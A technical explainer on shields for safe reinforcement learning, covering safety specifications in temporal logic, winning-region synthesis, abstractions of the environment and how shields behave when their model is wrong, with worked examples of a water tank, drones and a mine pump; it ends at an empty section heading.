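# The Limits of Shielding in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Environment Models, Safety Specifications and Shield Failures

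## What is a shield, and what does it guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. AlphaGo, the program famous for playing the board game Go, learned this way, and researchers have since applied the method to driving, manufacturing and healthcare, where a wrong action can do real damage.

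A shield blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to a violation of a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. It works both during learning and after deployment. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from the specification and a model of the environment, and its guarantees hold only relative to these two inputs.

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for designs too complex for engineers to prove correct. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may take account of car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and verifying all of it may be infeasible. Three rules matter most: the two roads must never have a green light at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches,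 and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's output and changes any output that breaks a rule. It must satisfy two requirements, correctness (the combined system always obeys the rules) and minimum interference (the shield changes an output only if it must, and as little as possible).

A shield that keeps a car from driving off a cliff has to intervene long before the edge, because the car takes time to stop after the driver brakes. A traffic light, by contrast, turns red when the controller tells it to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield that plans ahead for a learning agent, as the car's shield must.

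### Why trial and error is unsafe

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action, and a reward for each transition. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use a delivery drone as their example. The states are the cells of a grid, some of which contain buildings, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. Wind blows from the southwest, so a move north takes the drone one cell north with probability p and one cell northeast, perhaps into a wall, with probability 1 − p.

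An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

An agent can only find out what an action does by trying it. A designer can penalize crashing, but the agent has to crash to learn from the penalty. The danger also continues after the agent has learned the task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

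Könighofer and colleagues sort approaches to safe reinforcement learning into three groups, which reshape the reward, add a separate cost that the agent must keep low, or block unsafe actions as they come up. Shielding belongs to the last group and is the approach that offers a proof of safety.

### Writing down what must never happen

Shields enforce safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation occurs within a finite run and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. So is "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", because after 30 minutes it has either arrived in time or failed to. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived might still do so later.

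Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such statements about sequences of events. It adds operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds now and at every later step ("always"), and X p means that p holds at the next step. XX p refers to two steps ahead, and XXX p to three. LTL also has F ("eventually") and U ("until"), but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of course slides by Alechina and Logan, defines a safety fragment of LTL that omits them. The example that follows needs only G and X.

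Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. While it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in some way that nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to learn when to open and close the valve in order to save energy. Meanwhile the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve also wears out if it switches too often, so it must keep each new position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is:

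```
G(level > 0)  ∧  G(level < 100)
∧  G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧  G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The top line requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 at all times. Under the next line, if the valve is open now and closed one step later, it must also be closed two and three steps later, which makes three seconds in all. The last line is the same rule for opening.

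### From the specification to the winning region

The computation starts by turning the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads a sequence of events. Its state must record whatever part of the past matters to the formula. For the tank, this is only the valve's position and how long the valve has been in it, which gives six states: open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and the same for closed. Any event that violates the formula leads to an error state.

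The shield also needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues use an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, it has 100 states, one for each whole litre from 0 to 99. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in and up to 1 litre flows out, so the level stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 litres. When the valve is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1 litre. The model leaves out the heater and its energy use. Much of the method's appeal is that the shield's designer doesn't need to understand the problem the agent is there to solve.

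An abstraction can be crude, but it must be conservative, meaning that it must allow everything the real environment can do. It may also allow things the real environment never does. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre, a model that allows more is still valid, but more cautious than necessary.

Next, the automaton and the abstraction become one game. Each position pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, for instance "valve open for three seconds or more, level 57". The players are the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks among the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the play never reaches a bad state, meaning one that counts as a violation. The game has no probabilities. The wind may therefore push the drone northeast at any time, and a one-in-a-million gust counts for as much as an ordinary breeze.

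Combining the six automaton states with the 100 levels gives a game with 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state and another for anything the abstraction rules out, such as a sudden jump of 10 litres, for a total of 602. Reaching the second added state counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to be correct only in environments that fit the abstraction.

Solving the game means finding the states from which the environment can force the agent into a bad state. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states, repeatedly adding every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set collected so far. It stops when a round adds nothing new. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid every bad state forever, whatever the modelled environment does.

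Alechina and Logan give a small example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, where state 2 is bad and the agent can "stay" or "go". In state 1, the environment can move the agent to state 2 after either action, so state 1 is dangerous and is removed. In state 0, "stay" always keeps the agent in state 0, so the next round removes nothing and the winning region is state 0 alone. A final pass collects the safe actions in each remaining state. Here the only safe action is "stay", because "go" can lead to state 1.

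### The tank, worked through

The states in which the level is 1 and the valve has been closed for one or two seconds are dangerous, because the agent is not allowed to open the valve yet and the last litre may drain away in the next second. The next round adds "closed for one second, level 2", because the valve must stay closed and the level may drop to 1. In the state "open for three seconds or more, level 3", closing the valve can lead into the dangerous set. The agent can also leave the valve open, so the state stays in the winning region and the shield only removes the action "close".

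Once the agent closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain away. A tank that starts with 4 litres will still hold at least 1, but one that starts with 3 may end up empty.

Near the upper limit, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, each second adds 2 litres while nothing flows out. From level 93 the tank can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres, which is below 100, and the agent may then close the valve. From level 94 it can reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which violates the formula. So the shield blocks opening at every level above 93, even though a tank at 94 litres is safe at that moment and would often stay well short of overflowing.

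The same reasoning settles every case in which the valve has held its position for three seconds and the agent is free to switch:

| Valve position | Level (whole litres) | Action the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 94 or more | Opening |
| Closed | 1 | Staying closed |
| Open | 3 or less | Closing |
| Open | 98 or more | Staying open |

Everywhere else the agent can do as it pleases, and most of the 602 states are in the winning region.

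Computing this shield took less than a second, but larger problems are harder. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, but Alechina and Logan point out that the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The environment model is usually the bigger problem. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states once designers remove features irrelevant to safety, but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer say their own tool, Tempest, is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

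### Before or after the agent's choice

Engineers can attach the finished shield in two ways. Before the agent chooses, a pre-shield looks up the current state and lists every action that leads into the winning region whatever the environment does next. The agent must choose from this list. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, the list contains only "close". A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, lets it through if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

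Alshiekh and colleagues write g for the current state of the game, l for the latest observation, δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows if the agent takes action a, and W for the winning region. The pre-shield returns the set {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}. The post-shield returns a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise some fixed action a′ with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W. Both shields use the same game and winning region.

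The choice between them is mostly practical. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, and only some algorithms have a version that does. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that won't be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But replacing actions can interfere with learning, because the agent may be rewarded for an action it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent rank several actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

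### Two promises, and what they rest on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields provide both guarantees that Bloem and colleagues had set out. Correctness holds because the play starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that keeps the play inside the region. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent always has an action available and never reaches a bad state. The proof holds however the agent learns, and even if it learns nothing.

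The shield interferes minimally because it blocks an action only if, in at least one environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would leave a nonzero chance of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. The shield has to block such an action because its inputs don't rule that environment out. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the same property as maximal permissiveness, meaning that the shield disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The shield doesn't change the behavior of an agent whose policy is already safe in this sense.

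However, a shield is minimally interfering only relative to its model. A shield computed from a very cautious abstraction will block many actions that would be harmless in the real environment and still count as minimally interfering.

The early experiments agree with the proofs. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a robot in two grid worlds with walls, bombs and a moving opponent, and only the unshielded robots accumulated negative rewards. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but still crashed at the end of training without one. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shielded agent scored about as well as the unshielded one and never broke the two rules about when to surface. In the tank, the shielded learners also found the best policy much sooner.

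These were friendly conditions, though. The abstraction of the grid worlds was exact, and the *Seaquest* shield took its inputs directly from the state of the simulator. Outside a simulator, four premises have to hold before the proof applies, and the tank shows how each could fail:

- The model is right. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at level 93 can bring the tank to 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres, and the shield permits it. As Könighofer and colleagues put it, a shield cannot protect against a danger that its model leaves out. The model must also track the right quantities. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at speed, so a model that records only positions cannot tell the two cases apart.
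- The shield reads the current state correctly. If the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield allows the valve to open and the level can reach 101. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about vision: a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly.
- The specification captures what its writers meant. The tank's formula covers the level and the valve and contains nothing about temperature. An agent that saves energy by letting the water go cold breaks no rule.
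- A safe action exists. Suppose the valve had to keep each position for 50 seconds instead of three. Even at level 1, opening it could then bring the tank to 1 + 50 × 2 = 101 litres, while leaving it closed would sooner or later let the tank run dry. No controller can satisfy that specification against everything the model allows. In the usual term, it is not realizable, and the winning region is empty.

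When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirement. One common way is to accept a small risk. A probabilistic specification limits the chance of reaching a bad state, usually within a fixed number of steps. For the drone, it might cap the probability of hitting a building within the next 20 moves at 5%.

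## How closely must the abstraction match the real environment?

The proof that a shield is safe holds only if its abstraction is conservative, allowing everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition using a function f that labels each real state with whatever the model tracks. For the tank, f keeps the water level and discards the temperature. The abstraction is an automaton that reads one label and one action at each step, and only some of its states are legal. For every run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that can happen in the real environment, the automaton must stay in its legal states while it reads (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁) and so on. If Real is the set of label-and-action sequences that can happen, and Model is the set that the automaton accepts, then Real must lie inside Model:

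```
Real ⊆ Model
```

Real must lie inside Model, but the two need not be equal, because the shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation in some sequence Model accepts. If Model includes every real sequence, the shield accounts for all of them. Extra sequences can only make the shield block more actions, but it offers no protection against real sequences missing from Model.

If a careful designer sets the tank's maximum inflow to 3 litres a second in the model, although the real valve never lets in more than 2, the shield blocks opening the valve above 90 litres instead of above 93. This is safe but slightly stricter than necessary. If the designer also raises the modelled maximum outflow from 1 litre a second to 2, the modelled level can fall even while the valve is open, because 1 litre may flow in while 2 flow out. The agent then cannot guarantee that the tank never empties,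 so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

A single observed jump that the abstraction forbids proves the abstraction wrong, but even a year of test runs without one does not prove that the condition holds. Designers therefore need some other reason to believe their bounds, such as the limit that the width of the inflow pipe puts on the flow.

### Leaving features out

The easiest way to shrink a model is to drop features of the environment. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest dropping the temperature and the position of the goal. The goal's position affects which moves earn a reward, but not where a gust carries the drone.

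One way to find the features that matter is to list those in the specification, add everything that influences how they change, and repeat until the list stops growing. For "the drone never hits a building", the list starts with the drone's position and then adds the wind, which affects the position. If the drone needs several seconds to stop, its speed belongs on the list too. Temperature can be left out unless, for example, cold air weakens the motors.

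A model can leave out even a feature on this list, as long as it allows everything that could happen under any value of that feature. For example, the tank's outflow depends on who is taking a shower, but the abstraction leaves out people and allows any outflow between 0 and 1 litre in every second. Fixing the feature at one value instead is dangerous. A model that treats every car as parked leaves out the case where a moving car is about to hit the wall. A model that allows every speed at every moment is sound, but the shield may find hardly any safe actions.

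Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool that fixes omitted variables at the values they have in the model's starting state. They warn that omitting a variable can make the shield unsound, meaning that it permits actions that lead to a violation. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only keeps track of performance. In their running example, a player must keep a ball bouncing. The model's counter of the player's hits can be omitted because it only affects cost, and its clock can be omitted because it is always zero when the player has to decide.

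Dropping features helps because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the computation needed to build a shield doesn't depend on the parts of the state space that are irrelevant to safety. The learning agent can work with a very detailed environment while the shield tracks two or three numbers.

### Merging states

Designers also shrink models by treating several states as one. Suppose a drone flies along a row of eight cells with buildings in cells 1 and 8, and must move one cell west or east at every step. An exact shield blocks only two of the twelve moves available from the open cells, west from cell 2 and east from cell 7.

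A coarser abstraction merges the cells into the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. The outer pairs count as bad because they contain buildings. In this abstraction, a drone that moves west from {3,4} may stay in its pair or enter {1,2}, so the shield has to block the move. In the real environment, the move leads from cell 4 to cell 3 or from cell 3 to cell 2, and both are harmless. The shield also blocks harmless eastward moves from {5,6} for the same reason.

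| Blocks in the model | Cells in the winning region | Harmless moves permitted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight single cells | 2 to 7 | 10 |
| {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8} | 2 to 7 | 8 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 3 to 6 | 4 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | none | 0 |

Every model in the table satisfies the soundness condition. The model with five blocks permits twice as many moves as the one with four, because its boundaries separate the buildings from the free cells. The placement of boundaries can therefore matter as much as their number.

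Merging also loses more information with each step. Two moves east from cell 4 take the drone to cell 6. In the model with pairs, the same two moves can end in {7,8}, a collision, because after the first move the model records only that the drone is in cell 5 or 6.

### Grids over continuous states

Heights, speeds and voltages can take infinitely many values, so the shield's designer has to merge states to list them. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, lay a grid over the state space and treat each cell as one state. In their version of the bouncing ball, the state is the ball's height and speed. The player chooses every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball, a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce takes away a random 3% to 15% of the speed. The ball must never come to rest.

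The game on the grid has a transition from cell C to cell C′ under an action if that action can lead from some state in C to some state in C′. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe in this game is also safe for the original system. The proof works because the transitions include everything the ball can do, plus some things it can't.

Transitions between cells are hard to compute because each cell contains infinitely many starting points. For general systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine which cells are reachable. The method therefore samples a grid of points in each cell, with n evenly spaced points along each dimension, and simulates 0.1 seconds from each to see where it lands. With two dimensions and n = 4, that takes 16 simulations per cell and action. Sampling can miss transitions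 but never adds false ones, so its errors can only make the shield too permissive, and the proof doesn't cover the shield that the method produces.

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields by letting an agent choose random actions under them for a million episodes. With cells 0.02 wide, they found an unsafe run at n = 2 but none at n = 4, 8 or 16. In a second test case, a converter that turns 10 volts into 15, cells 0.05 wide and n = 2 gave a shield that passed the same kind of test without a violation. With n = 3 or 4, the same grid yielded no shield, because the extra samples revealed transitions that the n = 2 samples had missed, and these made the starting state impossible to certify.

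These tests are good evidence that the missing transitions rarely matter, but they ran in the same simulator that supplied the samples, so they don't show whether the simulator matches a real ball. They also used a random agent, which doesn't seek out the few states where a transition is missing. A trained agent may visit those states often if they yield high reward. Brorholt and colleagues sensibly chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and so rarely test the shield.

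### Enclosures and formulas over numbers

Reachability analysis avoids missing transitions by computing an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The enclosure may also include states the system cannot reach, and computing it takes longer than sampling. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues computed the ball's transitions with JuliaReach, a reachability tool. On a grid with cells 0.01 wide, this took 41 hours, against 19 minutes for sampling with n = 4. A run with a coarser time step took more than 24 hours and classed the starting state as unsafe. With cells 0.02 wide, where sampling had produced a working shield, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy existed. The ball is a favourable case for this approach because its equations of motion are linear.

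Enclosures take less computation if the shield computes them only for the states the system visits. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) builds a post-shield that starts from the current state and encloses everything the system could reach within a short horizon, under any available control input and any disturbance within fixed bounds. The shield replaces the system's nonlinear equations with a polynomial and adds a margin large enough to cover the difference. The enclosure keeps track of how outcomes depend on inputs, so the shield can work out which inputs might lead to a collision with an obstacle. If the agent chooses one of them, the shield replaces it with the closest safe input.

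Kochdumper and colleagues prove that no disturbance within given bounds can drive the system into an obstacle before the planning horizon ends. The proof uses no sampling, but it depends on the bounds, which they suggest estimating from measurements of the physical system. The guarantee covers only that horizon, which ranges from 0.5 to 3 seconds in the benchmarks, whereas a winning region's guarantee lasts forever. The shield replans before each horizon ends, which makes a dead end less likely but doesn't rule it out.

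The benchmarks have 4 to 10 state variables. To reduce computation at run time, Kochdumper and colleagues can compute enclosures in advance for pieces of the state space, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Symmetry reduces the number of pieces. A car responds to steering in the same way at any position and heading, so only its other variables need to be divided.

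In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) instead put the numbers into the specification. Ordinary LTL combines statements that are true or false, and their version also allows comparisons such as y ≤ x. In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the agent answers 11 at the second step. The shield changes the 11 to 10, the only answer that satisfies both rules.

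The infinitely many values of x fall into three classes according to which combinations of comparisons the agent can still make true: 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, adds a formula that records what the agent can do in each class, and solves the resulting finite game. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the finite specification is realizable exactly when the original is, and that any agent combined with the shield satisfies the original. These guarantees do not depend on sampling. The method works only for kinds of arithmetic in which an algorithm can settle the logical questions involved, which excludes some specifications.

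The computation needed to build the abstraction depends on the number of comparisons in the formula, not on how finely x is measured. Three comparisons give 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false. Inputs are classed by which of these combinations they leave open to the agent, so there are in principle 2⁸ = 256 classes. Designers can save time by dropping some of them. For example, an x of 9 leaves the agent strictly fewer options than an x of 8 or less, so a shield that treats all of these inputs as 9 is still correct. However, it will override harmless answers, such as a y of 2 when x is 0. Rodríguez and colleagues note that engineers usually don't compute the most permissive shield, for efficiency.

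### Cost, and models that write themselves

The main obstacle for grids is the number of dimensions. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues' 2025 tool uses a grid with 1,300 divisions for speed, 550 for height and 2 for whether the ball has stopped, or 1.43 million cells. Computing the shield took 218 seconds with three sample points per dimension. Adding another quantity with 1,300 divisions would multiply the number of cells by 1,300 and the simulations per cell by 3. If the time grew in proportion, the computation would take about ten days, and adding a second such quantity would make it take about a century.

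For the ball, a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield or one in which no action counts as safe. Changing the coordinates can work better, though someone has to find the right ones for each system. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) replaces the ball's height with its mechanical energy, so that the boundaries of the grid follow the ball's motion more closely. Users of the 2025 tool can also change coordinates by modifying their model. Across three case studies, such changes shrank the grid, often by several orders of magnitude. In extreme cases, a simple grid works in the new coordinates when no grid works in the original ones.

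The finished shield, by contrast, is easy to shrink. Brorholt and colleagues merge neighbouring cells in which the shield permits the same actions, which reduces the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. Merging cells before solving the game restricts the agent more, but merging them afterwards does not, because the shield's decisions stay the same.

Recent tools also take over part of the modelling. Uppaal Coshy computes a shield from any model written in the language of Uppaal, an established tool for modelling timed systems, but it covers random effects less systematically in exchange for this generality. In the 2023 method, the designers worked out by hand how to cover these effects, for instance by assuming the worst bounce. The 2025 tool draws random outcomes from the simulator instead, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss corner cases. Tests found no unsafe run in 10,000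 trials for each of four models, which supports a safety rate of at least 99.47% per run. That is much weaker evidence than a million runs without a violation. The user also has to decide how the tool treats states outside the grid. By default, it reports an error if the ball leaves the grid, but one setting counts every departure as safe, which makes the shield more permissive.

Pranger and Könighofer go further with MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and other moving actors. A single command turns the definition of one of these worlds into a model from which their tool can compute a shield. The model matches the simulated world by construction, and the user doesn't have to write the model or the function that translates the agent's observations into its states. The generated model treats other actors as opponents. In one example, an adversary follows a fixed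 patrol route, but the model lets it move against the agent at every turn. Allowing these extra moves errs on the side of safety, and in the experiment the shielded agent still learned quickly to reach its goal.

Automatic generation does not solve the hardest parts of the problem. It works for MiniGridSafe, where the simulator is a small grid with explicit rules. For other environments, users must write the model and the translation function themselves, which Pranger and Könighofer call "a formidable challenge". They plan to add translations for robotics simulators. A generated model would then match the simulator, but the simulator might not allow everything that a real robot can encounter. Generation also does not make the game smaller, and the tool still has to list every state.

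### When a coarse abstraction loses little reward

If a specification tolerates a small risk, merging states can reduce reward in a less obvious way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that keep the probability of a violation below a limit p, using models that may be estimated from data. The shield, which observes only the merged state, tracks the probability of a violation that it can still allow and divides this budget among the possible next states.

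They prove that such a shield is sound for any finite safety abstraction in their framework: every policy that complies with it respects the limit p. Their second theorem concerns reward and needs a further condition. The environment must be "conditionally deterministic", which means that every sequence of merged states and actions that can occur corresponds to exactly one sequence of real states. Under this condition, for every safe policy there is one that complies with the shield and earns almost as much. If each reward lies between −Z and Z and the discount factor is γ, the loss is at most

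```
2Zε / (1 − γ),   where ε = d / (d + p − b)
```

Here b, which must be below p, is the shield's upper bound on the risk from the starting state, and d is the largest gap between the shield's risk bounds and the exact values. With p = 0.05, b = 0.01, d = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and Z = 1, the loss is at most about 0.49, out of a possible total reward of 10. If the bounds are exact, d and the loss are both 0.

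A parcel-delivery drone illustrates why the condition is needed. Suppose each parcel has a 50% chance of being urgent, which is revealed at pick-up, and only urgent parcels earn a bonus for speed. A shortcut carries a 10% risk of a crash, a longer route carries none, and the limit p is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut only for urgent parcels is safe, because its overall crash risk is 5%.

Leaving urgency out of the abstraction is a reasonable choice by the test described earlier, since urgency doesn't appear in the specification and doesn't affect how the drone flies. But the shield then has a single budget of 5% for every drone that reaches the turn-off, and always taking the shortcut carries a 10% risk. The shield can therefore permit the shortcut at most half the time, so half of the urgent parcels go the long way round and the drone loses half of its bonuses. The policy that the shield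 rejects is safe, but certifying it would require knowing what fraction of parcels are urgent, which the abstraction leaves out. If the model kept urgency as a feature, the shield could assign a budget of 10% to urgent parcels and 0% to the rest, which averages to 5%.

If every move used the same amount of charge, the drone's past moves would determine its battery level exactly, so an abstraction could omit the battery level and still satisfy the condition. A feature violates the condition if it varies at random and the merged states carry no information about it. The theorem then gives no bound on the loss, although the loss may still be small. For example, if urgent parcels earned no bonus, the drone would have no reason to treat them differently, and omitting urgency would cause no loss.

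## What does a shield do when the environment breaks its model?

When the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute stops restricting the agent. The reason lies in how they define the safe positions of the game:

```
(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))
```

Q is the set of states of the specification's automaton, and F is the subset without a violation. Q_M is the set of states of the abstraction, and F_M is the subset of legal states. The part before ∪ ("or") covers every position in which the agent has kept the rules. The part after it covers every position in which the abstraction has left its legal states because the environment made a move that the model forbids. These positions count as safe even if the agent has already broken the rules, for example by letting the tank overflow.

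Alshiekh and colleagues merge the impossible water levels into the extra winning state of the tank's game, a "paradise state" that the game never leaves. Without some such rule, no shield would exist, because the environment chooses the next water level. If an impossible level counted as a loss for the agent, the environment could win from anywhere by choosing one.

A pre-shield lists every action that leads into the winning region. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, every action leads to the paradise state, which belongs to the winning region, so the pre-shield lists every action from that step on. For the same reason, a post-shield lets through whatever the agent chooses.

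### A worn valve

The worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, while the model allows at most 2. If the agent opens it at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and nobody draws water, the level is 96 after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three, which is an overflow.

Whether the shield can detect this in time depends on how precisely it measures the level. The specification needs only three labels: below 1 litre, 1 to 99, and above 99. A shield with only these labels would get the same one at 93, 96 and 99 litres, and the label would change only at the overflow. But a game with 100 levels and a limit at exactly 93 needs readings in whole litres. With those, the shield reads 96 after the first second, when the abstraction allows at most 95. It detects the mismatch two seconds before the overflow and responds by allowing every action.

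At 96 litres the agent can still prevent a flood by closing the valve. This breaks the three-second rule, but that rule only protects the valve from wear. The agent can also leave the valve open and flood the room. Even if the shield ignored the contradiction and continued from 96 litres, it could not help, because "open for one second, level 96" is outside the winning region: two more seconds of modelled inflow could bring the tank to 96 + 2 × 2 = 100. No action is certain to satisfy both rules, so the designer would have needed to choose a fallback action in advance.

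Detection also depends on how much water is being used. If a shower draws 1 litre every second, the tank gains 2 litres a second, which could also happen with a healthy valve. The level goes from 93 to 95, 97 and 99, and nothing contradicts the model. If the shower stops after the first second, the level goes to 95, 98 and 101, and the contradiction appears only at 98, one second before the overflow.

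### Mismatches that leave no trace

The shield can detect the jump to 96 litres as a mismatch, but it cannot detect others. Suppose a construction crew puts up a crane in a cell that the drone's model records as free, and the drone flies into it. Every position up to the crash is legal and the model allows every move, so the shield never intervenes. Checking the readings against the model more often would not help, because the model has no feature that the crane changes.

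A mismatch can also leave the agent safe but unable to make progress. Suppose a shield keeps the drone out of a narrow street while another drone is in it, and the designers assumed that every drone eventually leaves. If the other drone breaks down there, the shielded drone waits forever without violating any safety rule. No sensor reading contradicts the model, because the other drone could still leave at any later moment.

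### Stating the assumptions

In both cases, part of the difficulty is that the designers' assumptions are buried in the model. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that makes them explicit. A GR(1) specification has the form

```
(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ)  →  (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)
```

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the guarantees that the system (s) must provide if they hold. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ is a rule for every step, and each J is something that must happen again and again, since GF means "always, eventually". Solving the game for such a specification takes polynomial time in the size of the game, which avoids the doubly exponential time of full LTL.

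The implication in a GR(1) formula has the same consequence as the paradise state. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so once the environment breaks an assumption, the controller can do anything and still satisfy the formula. GR(1) does add a list of assumptions that people can read and a program can check.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, explain their method with Minepump, a standard example of a controller that keeps a mine from flooding. The environment sets two readings, high water and methane, and the controller switches the pump on or off:

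```
Assumption 1:  G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater)
Assumption 2:  G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)
Guarantee 1:   G(highwater → X pump)
Guarantee 2:   G(methane → X ¬pump)
```

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and Y refers to the previous step. Under assumption 1, two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water. Under assumption 2, high water and methane never occur together. The guarantees require the pump to run after high water and to be off after methane, because pumping in methane can cause an explosion. When the sensors detect neither high water nor methane, the shield leaves the agent free to pump, for example while electricity is cheap.

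If high water and methane do appear together, no action satisfies both guarantees, because guarantee 1 requires the pump to run in the next step and guarantee 2 requires it to be off.

### Repairing the specification

Georgescu and colleagues add a program that checks every step against the assumptions. When it finds a violation, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification in four steps:

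1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply delete assumption 2.
2. A synthesis tool tests whether the guarantees are realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, the repair skips the next step. In the mine they aren't, because the environment can now turn on both readings at once.
3. The synthesis tool produces a counter-strategy, a plan by which the environment can force a violation, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until the plan no longer works. This may take several rounds. In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane.
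4. The synthesis tool computes a new winning region, and the agent continues under the new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, that it allows the events that triggered the repair, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees become stricter. These are weak conditions, since a specification with no guarantees at all would also meet them. Their search reaches such a specification only if every stricter candidate fails.

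The method works less well for assumptions about what happens eventually. Georgescu and colleagues also tried requiring that high water always clears in the end. The synthesis tool rejected this requirement because methane might stay forever, and the pump could then never run. They had to add the assumption that there are always, eventually, two methane-free steps in a row. This makes a hidden assumption explicit, but no finite run can refute it, because the methane may always clear later. Their checker can only warn that two such steps have not occurred for a long time, and the warning does not immediately start a repair.

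### Tests in the mine and under water

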